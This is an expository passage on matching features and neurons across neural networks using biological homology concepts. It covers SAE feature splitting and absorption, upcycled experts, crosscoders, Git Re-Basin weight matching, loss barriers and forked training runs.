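Suvorikova and colleagues proved this for a split in isolation. In a full dictionary, all features compete for the same material, so the shares are less tidy. They compared two SAEs trained on the same small story-writing model. Both SAEs had a feature for words such as "mom" and "dad". One feature sent 98.75% of its material to the other, but this was only 54.76% of what the other received. A one-to-one match would hide this imbalance. The method needs only activations on the same text, so it should also work between separately trained models.

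### Feature splitting and absorption

A one-to-many match may be due more to the SAEs than to the models. Feature splitting occurs when a property has one feature in a small SAE but several in a larger one. Chanin and colleagues expected to find a feature for words beginning with L in an SAE with about 16,000 features, fitted to the language model Gemma-2-2B. They found one for lower-case "l" and another for upper-case "L" instead. Both are easy to interpret, and together they cover the original property.

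Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its decoder vector contained some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was small, but the "short" feature activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the general feature did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the component, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter.

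Training encourages absorption because it penalizes SAEs for using many features at once. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an accurate description would need two active features, a general one for words starting with S and a specific one for "short". The SAE can get the same reconstruction from the specific feature alone by adding the general feature's direction to it.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy dataset. A general property was present in 25% of examples and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. The SAE learned a general feature that was active only on the remaining 20%. Suppose model A's SAE avoids absorption and model B's doesn't. The two general features then correlate at 0.87 and the two specific features correlate perfectly, so the reciprocal rule pairs them correctly. But B's specific decoder vector is the sum of the general and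 specific directions. If these are at right angles and equally long, its cosine similarity with A's specific vector is only 0.71, even after perfect alignment. Two features can therefore be active on exactly the same inputs but have different effects when used for steering.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. They consider their rates conservative because their measure misses cases where several features absorb the property together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) is more cautious, noting that the rates depend on three thresholds set by hand, with no estimate of false positives, and that the "short" experiment supports absorption for only one feature in one dictionary.

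#### Whether larger dictionaries keep general features

If splitting continued indefinitely, there would be no right number of features to match. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits properties that form a hierarchy. In its example, larger SAEs split a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) into separate features for base64 digits, letters and other characters. On this view, splitting is not evidence about whether the model itself represents base64 as a single property.

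In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder vectors in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, so most of these features persisted instead of splitting into finer ones.

Some general features disappeared and then came back as the SAEs grew. For example, the best single feature for words beginning with "a" got worse at detecting them at first, then improved again at the largest sizes. There was no such decline when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many features per text as the largest ones did. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from limiting the number of active features too strictly.

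Small SAEs can also merge unrelated properties. One of the 4,096-feature SAEs had a feature that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate features for each. If model A has the small SAE and model B the large one, one feature in A will match several in B even if the two models are identical. Researchers should therefore refit both SAEs at several sizes and with a looser limit on active features before treating a one-to-many match as a difference between models.

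### Why splitting is not duplication

Splitting resembles paralogy because one unit on one side corresponds to several related units on the other. Gene copies can also diverge in function, as the upper-case and lower-case features seem to have done. Unlike split units, though, gene copies come from a duplication event.

Feature splitting normally involves no duplication event. Researchers usually train a larger SAE from scratch, so its two features for "L" don't descend from the single feature in a smaller SAE and were never copies of each other. A researcher can fit both SAEs to the same fixed weights, so the number of features for "L" can change even when the model doesn't. By contrast, the number of insulin genes in the human genome does not depend on how finely a laboratory reads it.

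Even when the two SAEs are the same size, a larger model may have more specialised features than a smaller one. This difference is real, but, as Olah noted, it does not come from a duplication event either. It is safer to describe B's two features as the joint counterpart of A's feature, and to reserve "paralog" for units with a copying event in their history.

### When developers copy parts of a network

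Developers do sometimes build larger models by copying parts of smaller ones, and paralogy then applies almost literally.

*Net2Net* (2015) introduced a way to widen a layer by copying neurons. Each copy keeps the original's incoming weights, so it has the same activation. If the original had an outgoing weight of 6, two copies can have 3 each, and the network still computes the same function. Identical copies would receive identical updates during training, so *Net2Net* adds a little random noise to let them diverge. As *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) explains, the procedure assigns each new unit to a source unit. A developer who saves these assignments has a complete record of the duplications, whereas biologists have to reconstruct gene duplications from the surviving genes.

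*Sparse Upcycling* (2022) copies a whole feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that contains its neurons. The copies become the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small network called a router sends each token to only some of them. The experts start identical, but the router starts with random weights and sends them different tokens, so further training makes them diverge.

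Depth expansion copies entire layers. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes copying layers that changed their input very little. The deeper model performed about as well as the original even before further training. *UpLoop* (2026) copies layers in two stages. To build a 16-layer model, it starts with four trained layers and stacks them twice to make eight. After further training, it places three copies of the middle four between the first two and the last two. The first of the original four layers ends up at positions 1, 5, 9 and 13. The layers at positions 5, 9 and 13 separated from one another at the second stage, and their common ancestor separated from layer 1 at the first. This history gives us the kind of rooted tree that OrthoFinder has to infer.

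#### A two-expert example

Suppose a developer turns a model's feed-forward block into two experts, and a neuron for legal contracts in the original block now has a copy in each. The developer releases the enlarged model, and two teams fine-tune it separately to make models P and Q. The original neuron now has four descendants, P1 and P2 in model P and Q1 and Q2 in model Q.

P1 and Q1 are orthologs, because both descend from the copy in the first expert and separated when the teams began developing the model separately. P2 and Q2 are orthologs for the same reason. P1 and P2 are paralogs within one model. P1 and Q2 are also paralogs, although they are in different models, because their lineages split at the earlier copying event. The alpha- and beta-globins of humans and chimpanzees are related in the same way.

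The labels change if the teams take separate copies of the original model first and each then makes its own two experts.

| Pair | Experts copied before the models separated | Experts copied after the models separated |
|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2, or Q1 and Q2 | Paralogs | Paralogs |
| P1 and Q1, or P2 and Q2 | Orthologs | Orthologs |
| P1 and Q2, or P2 and Q1 | Paralogs | Orthologs |

In the second history, both of P's neurons are co-orthologs of both of Q's, so matching P's first expert only with Q's first expert would be a mistake. The final networks could look alike under either history, so the researcher needs to know the order of events.

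In some recipes, only part of the model has this ancestry. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) replaces some of each expert's copied weights with new random values to help the experts specialise. The replaced parts have no ancestor in the original block. *Marco-MoE* (2026) cuts the block into slices, then copies the slices to make experts. Two copies of the same slice are paralogs, except for any weights the developers replaced, but two different slices are not, because they began as different neurons.

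#### How far copies diverge

Copies can remain very similar. In *DeRS*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) examined an upcycled vision-language model with four experts in each expanded layer. After fine-tuning, the experts' weights had cosine similarities above 0.999 with one another and with the original block. However, two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.999 differ by about 4.5% of that length, and a small difference may still matter.

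Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) note in *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* that identical starting weights can also make it harder for experts to specialise later. So when they adapted models to law and biomedicine, they trained each copied expert only on its own domain and held the others fixed.

The amount of training before and after copying also affects how far the copies diverge. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in the Skywork-MoE experiments, the average similarity between upcycled experts fell during training, and models with more similar experts tended to perform worse. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) suggests that experts copied from a model trained for very long diversify less easily because their weights are already close to optimal.

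These measurements also suggest that similar weights at corresponding positions are good evidence of copying, especially in models that have had little training since the copy was made. The features for upper-case and lower-case "L" would not show this sign of copying in their weights.

### Training one dictionary on both models

Crosscoders avoid pairing features afterwards by fitting one dictionary to both models at once. For each input, the crosscoder combines the two models' activations to compute a single strength $f_i$ for each feature. It then uses a separate decoder vector for each model:

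$$x_A \approx b_A + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^A, \qquad x_B \approx b_B + \sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

If both decoder vectors of feature $i$ are long, the feature helps to reconstruct both models' activations and counts as shared. If its decoder vector for model A, $d_i^A$, is close to zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to model B.

Training one crosscoder on both models removes one cause of false one-to-many matches, because the models no longer have dictionaries of different sizes. In the opening example, the crosscoder would have to describe both models with one broad feature or both with two narrow ones. If B really used different directions for the two narrow features and A used only one, the crosscoder could learn two features whose decoder vectors were parallel in A but not in B. Features can still split, and a shared feature is not evidence of common descent.

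#### Features that only seem exclusive

Early crosscoders found many features that seemed to exist only in a chat model and not in the base model from which developers had made it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these came from the training penalty. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse by adding this L1 penalty to its loss:

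$$\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

The crosscoder's penalty increases with the length of each decoder vector. If a feature is present in the base model but contributes less there than in the other model, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's base decoder vector to zero. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

The other problem is called Latent Decoupling. Suppose both models have the same feature, with a strength of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. Representing it as one shared feature gives a penalty of $1 \times (1+1) = 2$. Representing it as two features, one exclusive to each model, gives a penalty of $1 \times (1+0) + 1 \times (0+1) = 2$. Because the penalties are equal, they don't favor the shared feature, which is the correct description.

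Minder and colleagues tested whether features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B were really absent from the base version. They measured how well each feature could explain the base model's activations after rescaling. Most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test.

The fix was to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs. A shared feature then takes one place and a pair of exclusive features takes two, so duplicates leave fewer places for other features. The change also removes the direct penalty on the length of decoder vectors. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

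They also added features from each crosscoder to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the selected features that seemed most exclusive to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output near the start of a response, while the other half closed only 6%. In the original crosscoder, this ranking did not identify the important features. Even the improved version doesn't show whether a chat-only feature is new or an older one that has become active on different inputs.

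#### Crosscoders for separately trained models

Base and chat models share an ancestor, so they are easier to compare than two models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied crosscoders to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They were concerned that a standard crosscoder would miss features exclusive to one model, because it favours features that help to reconstruct both. Their version reserves part of the dictionary for each model. In artificial data where the true features were known, it found more of the exclusive features but generally also produced more false ones.

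On the real models, the new version found several Qwen features for different pro-China narratives, while the standard crosscoder found one broad feature. Here too, the number of features seems to depend on the dictionary as well as the model.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four separately trained language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder, so a researcher can run the SAE on one model alone. The shared SAE retained 96.6% of the variance that separate SAEs explained, and its features correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of separate SAEs matched after training. Part of this higher correlation may come from the training objective, which rewards features from one model for reconstructing the others.

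A control can show how many exclusive features the method produces when there is no real difference. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a "null crosscoder" for this purpose and requires the real one to find at least twice as many exclusive features. For two networks, the null could pair model A with a rotated copy of itself. Every feature would then have a counterpart, so any feature reported as exclusive would be a false positive.

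## Using connections as a counterpart to synteny

Correlation often matches a unit in one network about equally well to two units in another. Biologists have a similar problem with a gene and its recent copy, and they look at the neighbouring genes to tell the two apart. A neural network has no chromosomes, but a unit's neighbourhood might be defined by its number within its layer, the depth of that layer, or its connections to other units.

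### The order of neurons

A neuron's number is useless as context for matching if the two models started from different random weights, but very informative if they share an ancestor. A neuron keeps its inherited number throughout training unless a developer reorders the layer.

Developers rely on this when they merge fine-tuned models by averaging them weight by weight. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to stay in the same low-loss region, so their weights can be combined directly.

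Like gene order, neuron order is therefore inherited but has little or no effect on function. As long as the numbering doesn't change, a neuron can be matched by its number alone, without comparing its neighbours as synteny does. Pruning changes the numbering, because removing one coordinate shifts the number of every later one, much as a deletion shifts the later genes along a chromosome. Zhang and Goldstein compared Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, the larger model from which Meta's developers pruned it. When they plotted the matching coordinates of the two residual streams against each other, the points formed an irregular line with a slope of about one half. About half of the coordinates had survived, in their original order.

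### The order of layers

Layers have a real order because each one takes the output of earlier ones as input. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features from every layer of Pythia-70m (six layers) with those from every layer of Pythia-160m (twelve layers). Layers 1 to 3 of the smaller model, counting from 0, were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the larger one. The smaller model's last layer was most similar to the larger model's later layers. Middle layers also matched middle layers in the Gemma models, and the comparison of Pythia with Mamba had shown a similar agreement in relative depth.

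This order is too coarse to distinguish two candidates in the same layer. It is also weak evidence of descent, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have computed. Simple features therefore tend to come before the features built from them, even in unrelated models.

#### Layers inherited from another model

Layer order can record descent in detail when developers build one model from the layers of another. To find out which layers of Llama-3.1-8B had survived in Llama-3.2-1B, Zhang and Goldstein took each possible pair of layers, one from each model, and compared their value matrices using the same kind of test that MDIR applies to embeddings. The smaller model's 16 layers matched these layers of the larger model, which has 32:

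| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| 6 to 12 | 8, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 26 |
| 13 to 15 | 29, 30, 31 |

The developers removed eight pairs of adjacent layers and kept the rest in order. This is true synteny, because the surviving layers inherited their order from a common source, so a layer's neighbours can help to identify it. If layer 6 of the small model had seemed equally similar to layers 8 and 20 of the large one, layer 8 would have been the right match, because layer 6 lies between the small model's matches for layers 5 and 11 of the large model.

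One step in Zhang and Goldstein's full procedure accepts only matches that are in order, which would impose some of this regularity, but the separate comparisons of layer pairs already form a roughly diagonal pattern. The same comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have no known common ancestor, gives only noise. REEF, an older method that compares activations, gives similarities above 0.9 for some pairs of layers in these two models, so layers can evidently behave alike without being related.

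Synteny can also reveal duplicated layers. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so layers 8 to 23 occur twice. To tell an original DNA sequence from its copy, Gao and Miller (2015), in *Orthologs from maxmer sequence context*, check whether one match lies entirely inside a longer one. If it does, the shorter match probably belongs to the copy. In SOLAR, one match covers Mistral's layers 0 to 23 and the other covers layers 8 to 31. Neither lies inside the other, so the rule doesn't identify either copy as the original. This is correct, because the developers took both blocks from Mistral.

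### Connections to units that already match

Separately trained models have no inherited order, so the connections between units are the only detailed context left. Suppose a researcher is trying to match unit $a$ in model A with one of two candidates in model B, $b_1$ and $b_2$. Their activations correlate with those of $a$ at 0.70 and 0.68, which slightly favours $b_1$. The researcher has already matched two earlier units in A, $u_1$ and $u_2$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ in B, and now compares the weights from these units to $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$.

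| Unit | Weight from $u_1$ or $v_1$ | Weight from $u_2$ or $v_2$ | Cosine with $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | −0.4 | |
| $b_1$ | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.29 |
| $b_2$ | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.99 |

For $b_2$, the cosine is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.8 + (-0.4)\times(-0.5)}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.4^2}\,\sqrt{0.8^2+0.5^2}} = \frac{0.92}{0.93} \approx 0.99$$

Like $a$, $b_2$ becomes more active with the first input and less active with the second. Unit $b_1$ responds mainly to the second input, which makes it more active. Comparing connections therefore reverses the choice, matching $a$ to $b_2$ instead of $b_1$.

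Two weights are not much evidence, though. A pair of weights in a random direction would give a cosine this high about once in 22 attempts. With 100 matched inputs, the cosine between unrelated random weights would usually have a magnitude of about 0.1, so 0.99 would be far more convincing.

The result also depends on the earlier matches being right. If the researcher had mistakenly paired $u_1$ with $v_2$ and $u_2$ with $v_1$, the weights would become (0.8, 0.1) for $b_1$ and (−0.5, 0.8) for $b_2$. The cosines would be 0.86 and −0.83, and the researcher would confidently choose $b_1$. The arbitrary scale of neurons can also distort the comparison, so the researcher should rescale matched units before comparing their weights.

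In a transformer, neurons in different layers connect through the residual stream. The direct connection from one neuron to a later one is roughly the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. Rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors and leaves their dot product unchanged, so we can compare these connections across two models without first aligning their residual streams. The dot product doesn't capture indirect routes through attention or through neurons in between.

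### Why shared wiring is not evidence of descent

Whether shared context is evidence of common descent depends on how often it would arise without common descent. Five neighbouring genes can appear in 120 orders, so if function favours no particular order, two unrelated lineages have a 1 in 120 chance of having the same one.

Wiring fails this test because it largely determines function. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are active on the same inputs as $u_1$ and $u_2$, a unit in model B that combines them in the way $a$ combines $u_1$ and $u_2$ will respond much as $a$ does. Two models that learn this response from these inputs are likely to arrive at similar weights whether or not they share an ancestor. Shared wiring is therefore good evidence that two units have the same role, but weak evidence that they have the same origin.

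The contrast with genes is only partial. Gao and Miller note that biologists generally believe that orthologs still in their ancestral positions are under greater evolutionary constraint than other homologs.

The better counterpart to gene order is the set of arbitrary coordinates that researchers remove before matching units, such as the orientation of the residual stream that MDIR relies on. Researchers should examine these coordinates to find out whether two models are related. To match units across unrelated models, they should discard the coordinates and compare connections.

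A unit's connections are also less independent of its activation than gene order is of gene sequence. A unit's inputs and incoming weights produce its activation, so similar incoming weights partly repeat the evidence from correlated activations. Incoming weights can still help with inputs that were rare in the sampled text. Outgoing weights add more information, because two units can be active on the same inputs but have different effects on later layers.

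### Interologs and network alignment

Biologists also compare connections directly. If two proteins interact in humans and their homologs interact in dogs, biologists call the conserved interaction an interolog. The network equivalent would be a connection from $u_1$ to $a$ in model A and a similar one from $v_1$ to $b_2$ in model B, with counterparts in place of homologs. An interolog shows that a relationship between two proteins has persisted, but biologists must know which proteins are homologs before they can identify one.

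Network alignment is more flexible, because it uses the connections to help decide which genes to pair. In *Cross-species analysis of biological networks by Bayesian alignment*, Berg and Lässig aligned 2,065 human genes with 2,065 mouse genes, using gene activity measured in 79 human and 61 mouse tissues. They linked two genes in the same species according to how closely their activity rose and fell together across tissues, so these links are more like correlations between units than like weights.

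Berg and Lässig scored each possible alignment for similar links and for known orthology, and estimated from the data how much weight to give each score. The method could pair genes without similar sequences if their links agreed well enough, and could reject orthologs if their links did not. The best alignment paired 1,956 of the genes.

The method matched some pairs on links alone. It paired the human gene *OR1C1* with the mouse gene *Olfr836* at a link score of 16.1, compared with an average of 6.7 for orthologs. Both genes code for smell receptors in the same family, but their DNA is less than 60% identical, whereas human and mouse orthologs are typically about 85% identical. Berg and Lässig suggest that they are distant orthologs predating the split between humans and mice. If the two genes had already diverged from each other before that split, they would be paralogs by Fitch's definition,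 but the links cannot show whether they had.

In the other example, wiring and ancestry clearly give different matches. Human *HMGN1* belongs to a cluster of genes with similar activity. Its mouse ortholog fits the corresponding mouse cluster badly, with a link score of −12.4. The unrelated mouse gene *Parp2* fits it well, with a score of 25.1, so the method paired *HMGN1* with *Parp2*. Berg and Lässig predict that *Parp2* has a similar role in controlling access to DNA. An experiment that inhibited the *Parp* family in mice was consistent with this prediction but does not establish that *Parp2* took over the role of *HMGN1*. Berg and Lässig also acknowledge that selection for a function can make networks converge.

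#### How many matches the method needs to start

Berg and Lässig tested how much of a network the method could match from a few known pairs. They divided the human measurements at random into two halves and built a network from each, so every gene had a known partner. They then gave the method a small share of these pairs and had it find the rest. With less than about 2% of the pairs, it found no others. Above that threshold, it correctly matched more than 90% of the genes, typically within about five rounds. When they removed 95% of the links, the threshold rose to about 20%.

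The two halves came from the same species and differed only by measurement noise, so this was an easy test. Separately trained networks would probably need more initial matches. A researcher could measure the number needed by hiding most of a set of well-supported pairs and checking how many of the hidden pairs the wiring recovers.

### Weight matching in Git Re-Basin

The best-known method for matching neurons by their wiring comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). The method was developed to average separately trained networks, which requires reordering model B's neurons to best fit model A.

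A neuron's connections are hard to compare until we know which neurons they lead to, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the layers on either side. Let $W_\ell$ be the matrix of weights leading into layer $\ell$, with one row for each neuron, and let $P_\ell$ be the permutation that reorders that layer in model B. With the neighbouring layers held fixed, weight matching chooses

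$$P_\ell = \underset{P}{\arg\max}\ \left\langle W_\ell^A,\ P\,W_\ell^B P_{\ell-1}^{\mathsf T}\right\rangle_F + \left\langle W_{\ell+1}^A,\ P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^B P^{\mathsf T}\right\rangle_F$$

The brackets mean we multiply corresponding entries of the two matrices and add the results. The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights. In the example, pairing $a$ with $b_2$ would add 0.92 to the first term, while pairing it with $b_1$ would subtract 0.23.

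Finding the best order for a single layer is an ordinary assignment problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Leave every layer of model B in its original order.
2. Visit the hidden layers in random order, solving the assignment for each one with its neighbours held fixed.
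3. Repeat until nothing changes.

This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no data. Both networks receive the same pixels and use the same labels, so their inputs and outputs already correspond and can serve as the initial matches. The procedure always stops, but it may not find the best order. Like any one-to-one assignment, it also pairs neurons that have no real counterpart.

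#### Testing an alignment by its loss barrier

Ainsworth and colleagues judged an alignment by averaging the two networks in different proportions. Let $\theta_A$ be the weights of model A, $\theta_B$ the reordered weights of model B, and $L$ the loss. If both models have about the same loss, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac12\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

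For example, if each model has a loss of 3.0 and the worst mixture has a loss of 3.4, the barrier is 0.4. A barrier of zero means no mixture has a higher loss than the average of the two original models' losses. Researchers call such models linearly mode connected.

Weight matching removed the barrier between small networks trained on handwritten digits, and between sufficiently wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For networks trained on ImageNet, which is much larger, it reduced the barrier by 67%. Matching neurons by their activations gave similar results overall, as one would expect if wiring and activations carry much of the same information.

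The method worked less well on narrow networks, and Ainsworth and colleagues could not find connected pairs early in training. They also built a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, so ordinary training must favour solutions that can be connected. A high barrier may mean that no reordering connects the two networks, or that the algorithm missed one that does.

A low barrier does not show that any particular pair is correct either, because a few badly matched neurons may hardly affect the loss, and neurons with similar effects may be interchangeable.

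### Extending weight matching to transformers

For transformers, the alignment must also include a rotation of the residual stream. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) says that averaging usually fails on the raw weights but often succeeds after researchers account for the model's symmetries.

Theus and colleagues reached their barrier of 0.41 for two small GPT-2-style models in two steps. Weight matching, with one rotation for the residual stream and separate reorderings for the neurons and attention heads, lowered the barrier from 4.35 to 1.57 without using any data. They then trained the alignment to reduce the loss of the averaged model. The reorderings hardly changed, and nearly all of the improvement in this step came from adjusting the rotation.

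Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied these methods to larger published models. They also developed dual learned matching, which adjusts the coordinates of both models instead of fitting one to the other. The barriers for Pythia were:

| Method | 14M parameters | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
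| Weight matching | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching of one model | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

Perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's error, grows exponentially with the loss. For the 1B models, a barrier of 4.60 means the worst mixture has about 100 times the typical perplexity of the originals. With a barrier of 0.23, its perplexity is about 26% higher. The barrier also remained low for Pythia-6.9B but was much higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine whether two models can be connected.

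Weight matching was much less effective here than in the small GPT-2-style models. It barely helped Pythia-160M, slightly increased the barrier for the two larger sizes, and did not help much with three sizes of vision transformer. The large reductions came from learning continuous changes to the residual stream and to the coordinates inside attention heads. Li and Shen kept the order of neurons and heads that weight matching had found. When they allowed the order to change, no pair changed and the barrier stayed the same.

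One explanation is that weight matching had already found the right neurons and only the other coordinates needed adjusting. But Li and Shen also report that reorderings are hard to optimise in large models, so wrong pairs may have stayed in place. The low barrier is consistent with both explanations. The method also trains the alignment to lower the loss of the mixtures, so the low barrier is not an independent test of learned matching. Checking whether the neuron pairs are correct would require comparing the paired neurons individually.

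### Relations among matched features

SAE features have no simple list of connections comparable to a neuron's weights, but researchers can compare how the features in each model are arranged relative to one another. If the features for "angry", "sad" and "Monday" have counterparts in another model, "angry" should be closer to "sad" than to "Monday" in both. Lan and colleagues tested whether such relations agree across models. Like comparing connections, this method uses a feature's context, but the context is geometric.

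They first paired each feature with the most correlated feature in the other model, then compared the decoder vectors of the paired features using two measures that do not depend on how either model is rotated. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distances between features within each model and correlates the two sets. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is more lenient because it finds combinations of coordinates that agree across the models and allows some directions to be stretched.

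For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairing. The broad arrangement of the paired features therefore matches quite well across the two models, but the distances between individual features match only weakly.

Random pairs are an easy comparison, since they may match a feature for an emotion with one for a country. Lan and colleagues also shuffled the pairs within groups of related features, which is closer to the German–Dutch problem. For 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, SVCCA gave 0.83 for the original pairs and 0.15 for the shuffled ones. The relations could be used to distinguish a good set of pairs from one that only matched emotions with other emotions. The result was less clear for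 21 country features in two Gemma models, where the scores were 0.39 and 0.17, with a $p$-value of 0.07.

These scores describe a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues removed features for punctuation and similar tokens, which raised the scores considerably. They also required the two features in each pair to share a keyword among their strongest examples and, in the main results, dropped cases where several features had the same partner. They usually kept 10% to 30% of the pairs. The Gemma correlations also came from only 22,500 tokens, which is very few for rare features.

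Still, the relations add information that the correlations lack. Lan and colleagues found that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of around 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03. So features can be active on similar tokens in two models even when their decoder vectors are arranged quite differently.

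## Allowing for differences between training runs

When a feature in model A has no good match in model B, the models may differ, or the match may be missing by chance. Training either network with another seed might have produced different units. The researcher also has to train an SAE on each network, and a second SAE trained on the same network would find a partly different set of features. Comparing neurons avoids this second problem, because a researcher can read their activations directly.

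Randomness in network training and randomness in SAE training are easy to confuse because both can leave a feature without a partner, but only the first changes the network. If a feature disappears when the researcher retrains the SAE on the same network, its absence from model B's SAE is poor evidence that the models differ.

### Forking a training run

A new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the data and, for many image networks, the random alterations made to the pictures, called augmentations. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) varied these separately over thousands of runs. Changing only the initial weights gave test accuracy a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points, compared with 0.160 when all three changed. After a full training run, any one source of randomness caused about as much variation as all three together.

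To find out when the outcome of a run is settled, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, forked the training of image-recognition networks:

1. Train one network for a chosen number of steps.
2. Make two identical copies of it.
3. Finish training each copy with its own random data order and augmentations.
4. Measure the barrier between the two finished networks, counting wrong answers instead of loss.

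Frankle and colleagues treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they forked networks before any training, some mixtures of the two copies did no better than random guessing, except in the case of a small network for handwritten digits. With later forks the barrier shrank, and it disappeared early in training:

| Network | Images | Share of training after which forks have no barrier | Final distance between the copies, relative to the distance the weights travel in a whole run |
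|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | More than half |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | More than half |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | About half |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | About a quarter |

Copies that fork late have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. Frankle and colleagues tested this explanation on the two CIFAR-10 networks by training the copies for a full-length run after every fork, and the barriers were the same.

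Copies with no barrier between them still end up with weights that are far apart, as the last column shows. On the smaller image sets, two copies that forked late also disagreed about roughly as many test images as two that forked early.

### Whether neurons keep their roles after a fork

Forking a training run is the closest thing in neural networks to a species split, so neurons with the same index in the two copies are orthologs, even if a high loss barrier later develops between the networks. Measuring the barrier is a little like testing whether two populations can still interbreed, since two copies forked late in training can have their weights averaged into a working network, while copies forked early usually can't.

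Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained two copies of a network on the same data in the same order, but slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen moment. Changing a single weight at the start reliably led to a large barrier between the trained copies. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the barrier arises because the neurons in the two copies take on the same roles in a different order. If so, reordering one copy should remove the barrier, but reordering by weight matching did not lower it at all. They conclude that the copies probably learn different functions, although they can't rule out that a better algorithm would find an order that works. After an early fork, then, a neuron's ortholog may have a different role, and possibly no other neuron in the second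 copy has taken over the original's role.

Indirect evidence suggests that neurons mostly keep their roles after a late fork. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, trained two unrelated networks and found an order for the second network's neurons that matched them to the first's. They also forked both networks during training and applied the same order to the forked copies. The order worked for copies made after about the fifth pass through the data, which is also when forks of a single network stopped developing barriers. If many neurons had swapped roles after the fork, the order found for the parent networks should not have worked for the copies.

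*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) adds that when two forks have no barrier between them, the averaged network's activations at each layer point in almost the same direction as the average of the two forks' activations. However, both results concern whole layers or networks, so a few neurons could have changed roles without affecting either result much.

No published study appears to have tracked individual neurons through a fork, although the experiment would be simple. A researcher could correlate each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other and count how often the best match has the same number. Repeating this for forks made at different points in training would show when a neuron's number becomes a reliable guide to its role.

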